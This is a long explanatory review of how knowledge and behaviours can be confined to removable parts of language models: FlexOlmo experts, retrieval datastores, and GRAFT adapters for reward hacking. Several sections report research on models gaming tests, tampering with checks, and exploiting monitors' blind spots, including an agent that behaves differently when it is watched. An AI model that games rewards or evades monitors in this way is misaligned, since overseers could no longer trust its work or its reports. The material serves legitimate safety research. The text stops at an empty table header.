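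To withdraw a domain, the developer deletes its model. Li and colleagues say this guarantees that the system forgets the domain, provided the seed model never trained on it. They tested removal with small models and several seed corpora:

| Seed corpus | Perplexity with all models | Increase without the domain's own model |
|---|---|---|
| All eight domains | 17.2 | 9.4 |
| Wikipedia | 17.7 | 11.9 |
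| JavaScript code | 19.2 | 13.6 |

Removal did the most damage when the seed corpus contained only code, which had little in common with most of the domains. A seed corpus that included the domains gave the best predictions but made removal least effective.

Withdrawal also becomes harder as the system grows. Li and colleagues expanded it to 64 domains in four batches, starting each new model from a weighted average of existing ones. A model in the last batch can therefore inherit knowledge from one in the first, and deleting the earlier model doesn't remove that knowledge from the later one. Exact withdrawal would also require retraining every model descended from the deleted one.

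Running several complete models for every answer takes a lot of compute. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combines separately trained models into one mixture of experts. It keeps their MLPs as experts, averages their attention weights and then fine-tunes the whole network. The combined model needs less compute to run, but the averaging and fine-tuning both mix the influence of different owners' data in shared weights, so deleting an expert no longer removes the influence of its owner's data.

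### How FlexOlmo combines experts trained apart

In July 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities released FlexOlmo, which aims for the efficiency of one mixture-of-experts model without any joint training on the owners' data. Each owner trains an expert on its own computers and hands over only the weights. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, first trained a public model of 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text. Every owner receives a copy and does the following:

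1. The owner turns the public model into a mixture of two experts, both copies of its MLPs.
2. It freezes one of them, the public expert, along with the attention layers and everything else from the public model.
3. It trains the other expert on its own data, which in these experiments meant 50 billion tokens per owner.

Each owner trains an expert alongside the same frozen public expert, so the owners' experts can work together even though they were trained separately. When Shi and colleagues trained each expert without the public expert, the average score of a four-expert model fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

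The owners must also produce a router without comparing their data. A router holds one row of numbers per expert and scores each expert by multiplying the row's entries by the matching entries in the token's vector and adding up the results. In FlexOlmo, each owner makes the row for its own expert. The owner runs 1,000 of its documents through an existing embedding model, which converts each one into a vector, and uses the average of these vectors as the starting row. The owner then trains the row together with the expert, while the public expert's row stays frozen.

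This training compares the owner's expert only with the public one. Shi and colleagues prepare it for comparison with other owners' experts by adding a negative number to its score, so that the model selects it only for text that fits it clearly better.

Merging then means stacking the rows and putting the experts side by side. Suppose a router that runs two experts per token gives these scores: news 2.0, academic 1.8, public 1.5 and code 0.4. It runs the news and academic experts. If the news publisher withdraws, the developer deletes the news expert and its row, and the router runs the academic and public experts instead. No other weight changes, because none depended on the publisher's data. The remaining model is the one the other owners would have built without the publisher.

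An optional tuning step slightly weakens this guarantee. After merging, the developer can tune all the router rows together on public documents that resemble each owner's data. If an owner's expert is later removed, the remaining rows are still adapted to it. To make the withdrawal exact, the developer would have to restore the original rows or repeat the tuning without that owner. Skipping the step lowered the largest model's average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

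As with GRAM's modules, the developer can also switch on an expert for only some users, for example if a publisher's licence allows research but not commercial use.

### What the experts add, and what leaves with them

Shi and colleagues simulated seven closed datasets: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Together, the experts trained on these datasets and the public expert formed a model with 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active on any token. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model on 31 tasks, but the averages in its results table rise from 42.4 to 52.4, which is a 24% increase. Mathematics and coding account for about half of that rise.

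The FlexOlmo paper compared a smaller, four-expert version of the model with jointly trained models on 24 tasks. FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, and Branch-Train-Merge scored 43.4. An ordinary mixture of experts with unrestricted access to all the data scored 46.3 with the same training compute as FlexOlmo, which was enough to train on only half the data. With twice the compute, it could train on all the data and scored 51.5. Isolation therefore did not lower the average score at equal compute, but a developer who can pool the data and use more compute still gets a better model.

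Shi and colleagues tested opting out only for news. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected other tasks. For the other domains, the public model's score gives a rough idea of how much performance could be lost, since that model is what would remain if every owner withdrew.

| Data | Test | Public model | Owner's expert alone | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
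| Mathematics | Maths problems | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Creative writing | Continuing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Academic papers | Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| News | Continuing news articles | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |

News is one of the easiest domains to give up, because the public model already generates news text well. Losing the mathematics expert would probably reduce performance far more. The educational expert, for instance, scored only 13.6 on maths problems by itself.

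### What an expert reveals about its data

An owner who shares an expert also has to consider whether someone could recover the training text from it. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and let it write ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The rates were:

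- 0.1% for the public model, which had never trained on the mathematics data but could complete some very predictable passages
- 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert
- 1.6% for an ordinary model trained further on the mathematics data

A rate of about 70 documents in 10,000 may be acceptable for maths web pages but not for medical records. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to train with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the weights. Their test detects only near-verbatim copying, so it doesn't measure how many facts a person could learn by asking the model questions.

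The router row may also reveal information about the owner's data. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that FlexOlmo builds the row from the average embedding of the owner's private documents, and proposes mixing in public documents to obscure this average. FlexOlmo's owners train the row further before sharing it, so outsiders don't receive the exact average, but the row still has to indicate what kind of text the owner holds.

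### Smaller experts for Danish institutions

Danish Foundation Models, a project that develops open Danish-language models, based its design on FlexOlmo. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), hospitals, universities and public bodies in Denmark hold the text such models need but often can't share it. But each FlexOlmo expert adds 4.33 billion parameters, so a model with many contributors would soon be too large for these institutions' computers.

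Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, replaced most full-size experts with low-rank adapters. They subtracted the public expert's weights from those of an owner's expert and approximated the difference with two thin matrices. The rank is the width of these matrices, and a higher rank preserves more of the difference. They chose a rank for each expert by its score on nine multiple-choice tests:

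| Expert | Rank | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| News | 1 | about 1.5 million |
| Academic papers | 8 | about 12 million |
| Code | 64 | 93 million |
| Creative writing | 128 | about 190 million |
| Reddit | 128 | about 190 million |
| Mathematics | 2,048 | 2.97 billion |

The whole model has 10.75 billion parameters, compared with 33.27 billion for FlexOlmo with the same experts at full size. It also had a higher average score, 47.18 versus 45.46. Tests of reasoning generally needed higher ranks than tests of factual knowledge.

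The small experts may have lost some of what their owners contributed, despite the higher average. Pirchert and colleagues used broad exams and reading tests, and left out the tests of news writing, poetry, programming and scientific literature that Shi and colleagues had used. An adapter of rank 1 can hold very little of 50 billion tokens of news, and it may have scored best because it changed the public model least. FlexMoRE doesn't yet contain any Danish institution's data, because Pirchert and colleagues made all six small experts from FlexOlmo's published ones.

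### What withdrawal can't undo

FlexMoRE also shows how quickly an owner can lose control. It turned the published experts into new ones without the original data, further training or Ai2's involvement. If the news expert's owner withdrew it from FlexOlmo, the version in FlexMoRE would still exist. The Danish project eventually aims to let users download the experts they need and run them on their own machines, where owners could not delete them. Withdrawal works best when one organisation runs the model on its own servers and never releases the weights.

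Even deleting every copy of an expert might not be enough if other models have already trained on its answers. For example, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite Reddit posts as exam-style questions, and FlexOlmo's Reddit expert trained on these. If an author withdrew a book from GPT-4o mini's training data, anything from the book that had reached the Reddit expert through those questions would remain. An exact guarantee covers only the system that trained on the data directly. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports extracting data from language models even after exact unlearning.

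The same text may also be in the public data. Shi and colleagues created their news set by running a classifier over a web crawl and moving the articles it recognised out of the public portion. Articles the classifier missed stayed in the public portion, as did any forum posts that quoted the articles it moved. Facts are even harder to separate than wording. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, a base model trained without any cybersecurity papers had evidently learned much of the same material from ordinary web pages and code. A virology institute that withdrew its expert could be certain that its own papers no longer influenced the model, but the model might still know virology from other sources.

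FlexOlmo's guarantee also applies only to an owner's whole dataset. If one patient asks a hospital to delete a record, removing the expert would discard what it learned from every other patient. The hospital could instead retrain the expert without the record, but that might mean repeating 50 billion tokens of training. If the hospital had saved copies of the weights during training, as SISA does, it would need to repeat only the stages after the record first appeared. Records that patients are likely to withdraw may be simpler to keep out of the weights and in a datastore, where the hospital can delete them individually.

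## Can knowledge be kept outside the weights and revoked?

Deleting a record from a datastore doesn't change the network's weights, so it removes the knowledge completely only if the network never learned the record during training. Designs differ in how well they prevent the network from learning it.

### How a model consults a datastore

*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the nearest-neighbour language model. It searches a text collection for passages that resemble the current prompt, then looks up the word that followed each one.

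To build the datastore, the developer runs the network over the collection once. For every token, the datastore keeps the network's internal vector for the preceding text, along with the token itself. To answer a prompt, the network computes the same kind of vector and finds the closest stored ones. If d is a neighbour's distance from the prompt, the neighbours give the next token y a probability of

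P_kNN(y) = (sum of e^(−d) over neighbours followed by y) / (sum of e^(−d) over all neighbours).

The model then mixes this with the network's own prediction, using a fixed number λ between 0 and 1:

P(y) = λ × P_LM(y) + (1 − λ) × P_kNN(y).

Suppose a prompt ends with "a mass breakout from" and has three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 3. The first and third come from a Harry Potter novel and are followed by "Azkaban", the prison in those books. The second comes from a newspaper and is followed by "jail". The values of e^(−d) are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, so the neighbours give "Azkaban" a probability of about 0.76. If the network alone gives it 0.01 and λ is 0.5, the final probability is about 0.38.

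If the publisher withdraws the novel, the developer deletes its entries from the datastore. When no remaining neighbour leads to "Azkaban", the word's probability falls to 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. This probability comes from the weights, so editing the datastore can't remove it.

Khandelwal and colleagues added a datastore to a strong language model and improved its perplexity by 2.9 points, to 15.79, without further training. The datastore held the same Wikipedia text that the model had trained on, so deleting an entry would not have removed whatever the model had already learned from that text and stored in its weights.

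RETRO (Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) uses retrieved text inside the network. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes RETRO as finding chunks of text similar to the current one and reading them through cross-attention, a form of attention that brings in information from another text. RETRO's store holds raw text, so a developer could find a document's chunks and delete them. However, most retrieval methods add outside text without removing much knowledge from the weights.

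The simplest method is to have a search system find a relevant passage and put it in the prompt before the user's question. This works even if the developer can't access the model's weights. Deleting the passage prevents the system from finding it again but doesn't change the weights.

### SILO: risky text only in the datastore

Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, trained a network's weights only on text that anyone may use. They put copyrighted or private text in a separate datastore so that the owners of that text could withdraw it. They designed the system to address copyright and privacy, not dangerous knowledge.

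They first collected 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text. They trained their main model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on the part with the fewest conditions on its use, about 100 billion tokens. Of this, 59% was code and 27% was legal text, so the training data included few modern books and little news.

The table compares SILO with Pythia, a model of about the same size trained mostly on copyrighted or restricted text, by their perplexity on eight kinds of text. For each kind, SILO had a datastore of similar text with up to a billion entries.

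| Test text | SILO, no datastore | SILO, text in prompt | SILO, nearest neighbours | Pythia, no datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Medical research grants | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Product reviews | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
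| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, nearest neighbours closed 91% of the gap to Pythia, while text in the prompt closed only 27%. But news, emails and clinical notes, on which SILO did better than Pythia, raised the nearest-neighbour average a lot. Such texts often repeat whole phrases, which may make them easier to predict from a datastore. On medical research grants and Wikipedia, nearest neighbours closed only about half the gap, and on books 28%. The research grants are probably the best guide to scientific knowledge. The comparison also favours SILO, since Pythia had no datastore and improved when the researchers gave it one.

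Larger datastores steadily improved the results, but the network was the main weakness. Results improved a lot when the researchers replaced it with Pythia only for the network's own predictions, but only slightly when they replaced it only for computing the search vectors. A datastore therefore didn't fully make up for what the network had missed in training.

Min and colleagues tested withdrawal with the seven Harry Potter novels. They measured how well SILO predicted each novel when its datastore contained the other six but not the novel itself, and again when it contained none of the seven.

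| System | Average perplexity on the novels |
|---|---|
| SILO, no datastore | 17.4 |
| SILO, other six novels in the datastore | 12.9 |
| SILO, all Harry Potter novels removed | 16.5 |
| Pythia | 10.1 |

Removing the novels eliminated 80% of the datastore's benefit, and the rest came from other books. The experiment measures how much the novels contributed, but the design guarantees that deleted text can't affect an answer, because the model can't retrieve a deleted entry and the network was never trained on the owner's copy. Like FlexOlmo's, this guarantee doesn't cover other texts that quote the withdrawn ones.

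SILO also lets a developer see which datastore entries supported a predicted word, and who owns them. In one example, the model was predicting text from the sixth Harry Potter novel and found a passage in the fourth where the next word was "Azkaban". Min and colleagues note that SILO doesn't stop a model from copying text out of the datastore, and that a developer may still need permission to put the text there.

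### Removing facts from the training objective

SILO's network misses everything that an excluded document could have taught it, including language and general knowledge. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to exclude only specific facts. Later papers call their design a limited memory language model, or LMLM. It works in three steps:

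1. A language model marks facts in the training text and copies each one to a database as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, place of birth and Ajaccio. From Wikipedia, this produced 54.6 million entries.
2. The researchers insert a database lookup into the text wherever such a fact appears. During training, the network learns to write the query but not to predict the value that the database returns.
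3. When the finished model needs a fact, it writes a query. The database returns the value of the closest matching entry, and the model continues writing with that value in view.

The second step changes only which tokens count towards the loss:

loss = −(sum of log p(token | earlier tokens) over all tokens except returned values).

The network can read the returned value in its context, so training pushes it less to memorise that value. When a 382-million-parameter model of this kind wrote short biographies, a trusted source supported 31.9% of its claims, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

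Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They deleted the database entries for 5% of the data and compared the model with one that had never learned about those authors. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two, and the model kept its other abilities. But a non-significant result doesn't prove that the two models are the same. Also, because the authors were invented, the base model could not have read about them in pretraining, whereas it might have read about a real virus.

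### Facts that survive deletion

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, deleted one fact at a time from the database of a 382-million-parameter LMLM, along with versions of the fact under other names. After each deletion, they asked the model about the fact with lookups on and off. They ran 12,228 such tests.

With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. With lookups on, the rate was 0.7% with the published database and 13.6% with databases the researchers filled with near-duplicates. For example, they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but another entry still listed it as the "seat of government". The lookup found that entry, and the model gave the deleted answer.

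The lookup system made such errors more likely because it returned the closest entry even when the match was poor. Raeesi and Roed suggest also deleting entries with similar vectors, or storing different names for a fact as pointers to a single record. Both methods require the developer to decide which entries represent the same fact.

The 0.11% may understate what the weights still hold. In the audit's example of a test with lookups off, the lookup returns "unknown", and a model that has learned to rely on lookups may answer from that result rather than from its weights. Zhao and colleagues' model still completed 38.5% of a set of factual statements without its database, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary model. Some of these answers were probably guesses from context, such as the profession of someone described as Indian and born in 1968, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some facts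 remain in the weights.

Co-LMLM, the newer design by Feldman and colleagues, searches with one of the network's internal vectors instead of a written query. Each entry is a short span of text linked to its source document, so a developer could delete every entry from one document, but entries from other documents may still contain the same facts. The design passed the same TOFU deletion test.

Feldman and colleagues also blocked the model's lookups, forcing it to answer from its weights. The table shows scores for 360-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia.

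| Test | Co-LMLM with its store | Co-LMLM without lookups | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 31.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Facts about obscure subjects (PopQA) | 46.5 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| Difficult short questions (SimpleQA) | 21.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Completing factual statements (T-REx) | 47.4 | 27.4 | 46.3 |
| Accuracy of biographies (FactScore) | 34.2 | 18.7 | 10.0 |

Feldman and colleagues conclude that training moved factual knowledge from the weights to the store. The scores show that the model depends on its store, but they are weaker evidence that its weights hold less factual knowledge than an ordinary model's. The ordinary model scored almost as low on the first three tests and lower on biographies, and it did much better only on the factual statements. A larger ordinary model would memorise more, so a comparison at that scale would be a better test of whether the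 method keeps facts out of the weights.

### Memories made of learned numbers

Some recent designs also look things up, but their stores contain numbers learned in training instead of readable text. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Engram, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Engram uses the last few tokens to select rows from large tables and combines the rows into a vector. The network multiplies this vector by a number between 0 and 1, which depends on how well the vector fits the context, and adds the result to its own calculation. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model, has Engram layers in two of its blocks.

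Engram isn't suited to revocation. Each row corresponds to a short phrase, not a document, and every text containing that phrase helps train the row. Unrelated phrases can also share a row, because the formula that assigns rows sometimes gives them the same one. Deleting a row would therefore affect many sources without fully removing any of them. The tables also hold more than facts. Engram scored 3.4 points higher than a mixture-of-experts model of equal size on the MMLU exam, but 5.0 points higher on a set of reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the tables doing routine work that would otherwise occupy the network's early layers.

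*Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, from Apple, comes closer to making knowledge removable. The researchers sorted 3.2 billion documents into clusters by topic, then divided each cluster into smaller ones. Each cluster has its own block of MLP neurons. For each prompt, the system loads the block for the closest cluster at each level in use and adds it to a small main network.

The paper suggests that a developer could delete a block of memory or restrict who can use it. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers asked a model with 410 million parameters for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. When they blocked the one-sixteenth of the memory that best matched the questions, accuracy fell from 70% to 20%. They didn't report whether this also harmed the model's other knowledge.

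In that model, even the smallest clusters contain about 780,000 documents on average, so deleting a block can't remove just one document. The main network also trained on every document, so it may keep part of what the block contained. In this respect the blocks resemble GRAM's modules, except that an automatic clustering method, rather than the developer, chooses the topics.

### Could a datastore hold hazardous knowledge?

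The SILO and LMLM experiments dealt with facts and copyrighted text, not dangerous knowledge. A developer could adapt SILO by sorting text by hazard instead of licence, since even a public-domain paper may describe a dangerous method. The network would train on text filtered for hazards, and only vetted laboratories could search a separate datastore of virology papers.

Deletion from the datastore would then be exact, but the network could still have learned virology from papers that the filter missed or from ordinary biology. Similarly, Roland and colleagues' filtered base model had evidently learned some cybersecurity from web pages and code.

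Skills are harder to separate than facts. A database can store the temperature for a step in an experiment, but working out why the experiment failed requires combining many things, including knowledge that isn't in any single entry. Zhao and colleagues store only facts about named entities and describe going beyond these as a challenge. Co-LMLM stores free text, but its annotation rules specify the shortest span that answers a question. If a network were trained on a laboratory protocol with either method, it could still learn the order of the steps and the reasons for them, because both methods leave only the marked facts out of the loss.

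SILO avoids this problem by keeping the whole protocol out of training. However, the network then has to use a kind of text it never learned to understand, and SILO's results suggest that this limits performance. A vetted laboratory would want a network with strong general knowledge of biology, but such a network would also be more useful to an attacker who supplies the protocol.

An attacker could supply the missing knowledge by pasting the protocol into the prompt, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use hazardous text placed there. Someone who has the weights can go further and build a datastore from published papers. Khandelwal and colleagues adapted their model to new subjects by changing its datastore, without training. Being able to change the datastore this way makes it easy to put knowledge back as well as to revoke it.

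A developer who runs the model on its own servers has more control. It could limit each user's searches to entries they have permission to read, much as Fleshman and colleagues did with adapters, and withdraw that permission before the next question. It could also log which entries contributed to each answer, which might reveal someone assembling a dangerous method from many harmless-looking questions. Min and colleagues demonstrated the tracing needed for such a log, but they didn't build permissions or logs. Neither measure would prevent a wrongly approved user from copying the entries, which are readable text.

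Training the base model on filtered data makes these controls more useful, because an attacker without access to the datastore must then find the right documents and supply them to the model. That could be hard if the datastore holds unpublished results, but it is much easier if it holds papers available in any university library.

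## Can unwanted behaviour be trained into a removable part?

A developer can keep a virology paper in a datastore, but not a model's tendency to flatter users or cheat on tests. Such a tendency, or disposition, can appear in many subjects, including some absent from the training that produced it, and may need no knowledge beyond what honest work requires. Cloud and colleagues informally distinguish dispositions from capabilities. A capability is the processing a network needs to do something, such as find the shortest path to a red tile. A disposition determines whether the network goes to the red tile or a blue one when it could reach either.

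They expect capabilities to be hard to separate, because harmful and harmless tasks, such as hacking and security research, often require the same ones. A disposition to hack might be easier to isolate but riskier to delete, because the remaining parts would control the model in situations that the deleted part used to handle, without having been trained for them. Further training could repair the damage, but it could also bring the disposition back.

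### Rewards and loopholes

Many dispositions come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model's own attempts are the training data, so there is no fixed collection of documents to label. A habit that raises the reward becomes more common, so it appears more often in later training data.

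Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Developers often counter this with a monitor, which is a program or another model that reads the attempts and flags suspected hacks. They then subtract a penalty from the reward for each flagged attempt.

Penalising the hacks that a monitor flags can backfire if the monitor misses some kinds of hack. Suppose every successful hack earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 2. A flagged hack then earns −1 in total, but a missed one still earns 1. Training makes the missed kinds more common, so the developer sees fewer flagged hacks while the cheating continues.

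### Diamonds and ghosts

Cloud and colleagues first tried routing on this problem in 2024, with a small network that moved around a five-by-five grid. Each episode ended after 32 moves or when the network reached either a diamond, which the researchers wanted, or a ghost, which they didn't. The training program could identify only some of the diamond and ghost squares, chosen at random. The network could tell which ones, so it could behave differently when it was being monitored.

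In the ordinary version, the network received a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost that the program could identify and 1 for reaching anything else. It learned to avoid those ghosts but went to an unidentified ghost whenever one was closer than the diamond.

The routed version gave the same reward for diamonds and ghosts. Its network had a diamond expert, a ghost expert and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the program could identify the final square, gradient masks let the episode update only the matching expert, and the gate learned to favour that expert. Other episodes trained the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the gate to use only the diamond expert.

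With 5% of the squares identified, this network did about as well as the other methods did with 30%. It had some success even at 1%. Training only on episodes with a known outcome failed to produce the best behaviour when fewer than 40% of the squares were identified. The diamond expert almost never headed for a ghost, but it walked into ghosts that stood on its shortest path to a diamond. Its training had never penalised ghosts, so it had not learned to go around them.

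### How GRAFT separates hacks from honest work

In October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to language models. Their method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), freezes a finished model and adds two small MLPs to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the two adapters together add about 0.7%. Each training step works as follows:

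1. The model attempts tasks in the target environment, meaning the tasks and scoring program that the developer wants to train on. Both adapters are on.
2. The monitor checks each attempt. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, while flagged ones update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
3. The model also attempts tasks in an anchor environment, a similar set of tasks without loopholes. Here the forget adapter is off and only the retain adapter learns.

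After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The anchor environment addresses the risk that Cloud and colleagues described, because the part that remains has already been trained to work without the adapter.

The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by switching to hacks that the monitor misses. The doubling in step 2 helps to keep the monitor from acting as a mild penalty. An unflagged attempt changes two adapters and a flagged one changes only one, so without doubling, training would reinforce flagged hacks about half as strongly as unflagged ones. The optimiser normally divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which would cancel the doubling, so Ward and colleagues calculate that size as if there were no masks.

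GRAFT also changes how training scores attempts. The usual algorithm takes each attempt's reward and subtracts the average reward for a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose a flagged hack and an honest solution each earn 1, and two failed attempts earn 0. The average is 0.5, so the honest solution scores +0.5 and each failure scores −0.5. Only these three unflagged attempts update the retain adapter, and their scores add up to −0.5. This kind of imbalance made the adapter unstable when used alone. GRAFT averages only the unflagged rewards, which gives one third. The three scores become +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, which add up to zero.

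Hacks that the monitor misses still receive reward and update both adapters, so the retain adapter could learn them. Ward and colleagues offer three reasons why it might not. A model that already gets full reward from detectable hacks would get little extra reward from finding others. If it uses an undetected hack, the forget adapter may already make that hack likely, which leaves less for the retain adapter to learn. Absorption may also direct more of the remaining update to the forget adapter. The researchers describe their evidence for absorption as weak, because gradients in exploratory tests did not separate by adapter as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had reported.

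### An arithmetic puzzle with a weak test

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns both its solution and the test that checks it, so it can earn full reward by tampering with what it returns. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples that made it hack on 4.7% of attempts. The monitor caught every case of one kind of tampering and no cases of the others.

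With no safeguard, the model learned to hack on most attempts. With a reward penalty, it stopped using the kind of hack the monitor caught but used another kind on about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who saw only the rewards and the flagged hacks would have chosen one of these penalised models.

With GRAFT, the model hacked on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate to 1.6%, below the starting rate. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still hacked on about 22% of attempts, so the improvement came from routing and not just from deleting new weights.

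A version of the puzzle with no way to cheat was used to measure honest ability. According to the paper's text, GRAFT's solve rate was about 16 percentage points above the starting model's, but the averages in one of its tables, 79.2% and 60.2%, are 19 points apart.

Hidden hacks never became common during GRAFT's training on this puzzle. The experiment therefore shows that GRAFT did not push the model towards hidden hacks, but it does not show that deleting the forget adapter can remove them once the model has learned them.

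### Supplying the bad behaviour from outside

Inoculation prompting and preventative steering, two methods compared with GRAFT, also induce the unwanted behaviour during training and remove its source afterwards. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already elicits the bad behaviour, training pushes the weights less towards producing it. In preventative steering, the developer takes the average difference between the model's activations on hacking and honest attempts, adds this vector to the model's activations during training, and removes it afterwards. GRAFT's forget adapter serves a similar purpose, but it learns the behaviour during training.

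*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the first method by fine-tuning a model on programs written only to pass the visible test. Instructions that encouraged this kind of cheating protected the model much better than unrelated instructions did. On the arithmetic puzzle, both methods reduced hacking without eliminating it, and the resulting models were worse at the puzzle than GRAFT's.

The comparison with inoculation prompting is less certain than it looks. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the puzzle, reports that an inoculation prompt eliminated almost all hacking in Qwen3-8B. Ward and colleagues tried several inoculation prompts, but they did not tune the learning rate separately for this method, although they did for GRAFT, penalties and steering. When they changed the puzzle so that only half the prompts allowed hacks, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

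Deletion has a clearer advantage if users try to bring the behaviour back. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested a refined form of inoculation prompting on several sets of harmful advice. In the cases where the test was informative, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned when Africa and Holmes typed the training instruction into the finished models. The refined method replaces the instruction with an invented token that users cannot type, but the behaviour remains in the weights. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training.

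### Six toy environments

Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 135 million parameters in six simpler environments. In one, the model answers short factual questions and earns extra reward for adding certain emphatic words. The monitor recognises only some of these words. Half the prompts in each environment offered no reward for hacking.

Penalising or discarding flagged attempts produced models whose hacks were almost all ones the monitor missed. Models trained with GRAFT hacked least and still did better than the original model at the intended tasks. In some environments, the model kept using hacks the monitor missed throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter removed these too. This is better evidence that routing can remove undetected behaviour than the arithmetic puzzle was.

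But the toy experiments still used the monitor in part of the reward. Ward and colleagues found it hard to design separate anchor tasks for such a small model, so they reused the target environment with the forget adapter off and penalised flagged attempts there. These made up a fifth of all attempts. Without the anchor steps, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments and below the original model's in a third.

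The arithmetic puzzle was less sensitive to its anchor environment, a set of ordinary programming problems. Omitting these problems made no significant difference, though the researchers suspect it would in longer training. In reinforcement learning, a loophole in the anchor environment would be particularly harmful, because only the retain adapter could learn to exploit it.

The results also depend on the monitor's blind spots. Ward and colleagues chose environments and monitors for which penalties were known to fail, and they did not measure how often penalties fail in practice. They say they did not choose the blind spots to favour GRAFT. But when they swapped the detectable and hidden hacks in an addition task, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. The same swap did little harm in two question-answering tasks.

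GRAFT also needs some honest attempts to learn from. In a variant of a sorting task, the model tried to hack on every prompt, so training never rewarded an honest answer. A penalty did slightly better there because it created a stronger incentive to sort honestly. Across the toy environments, GRAFT often performed worse than penalties on the intended task. A developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing. Nobody has tested GRAFT with a language model as the monitor, which would be a likely choice in commercial training.

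### Learning from recorded attempts

A larger experiment used Qwen3-32B and ordinary fine-tuning. The training data was recordings of leading models working through multi-step coding tasks, and half of the recordings contained reward hacks. Ward and colleagues flagged a random fifth of the hacking examples and left the rest mixed with the honest ones. They used a random 1% of this unflagged mixture, hacks included, as anchor data. Hacks in the anchor data do less harm in fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning because the number of hacks in a fixed dataset can't grow during training.

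The GRAFT model never cheated on 99 new tasks, even with a prompt that told it to. The original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of the tasks. Without routing, the model cheated on about 80%. GRAFT solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained on filtered data.

Surprisingly, GRAFT did better than perfect filtering, which should leave no hacks to learn from. One possible explanation is that the forget adapter pushed the model towards cheating while the model trained on honest examples, so the retain adapter learned to push the other way. Deleting the forget adapter would then leave only the push against cheating. This may not be entirely desirable, since a developer might want the model to follow such an instruction when testing for loopholes.

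The evidence is also limited. Each method had only one training run, and zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true hacking rate of up to about 3%. Without the prompt to cheat, most methods hacked on fewer than 5% of tasks, so the test could hardly distinguish between them.

### Would a broader trait stay in one part?

Africa and Holmes ran an outside test of GRAFT, comparing it with their own method. They fine-tuned three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on answers that combined reckless advice about extreme sports with historical background. They wanted the models to learn the history but not the recklessness. They flagged every harmful example, so they did not test whether GRAFT works when a monitor misses some. The table compares GRAFT with ordinary fine-tuning. A language model scored the danger of each answer from 0 to 1.

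| Model | Danger, ordinary | Danger, GRAFT | Answers with history, ordinary | Answers with history, GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
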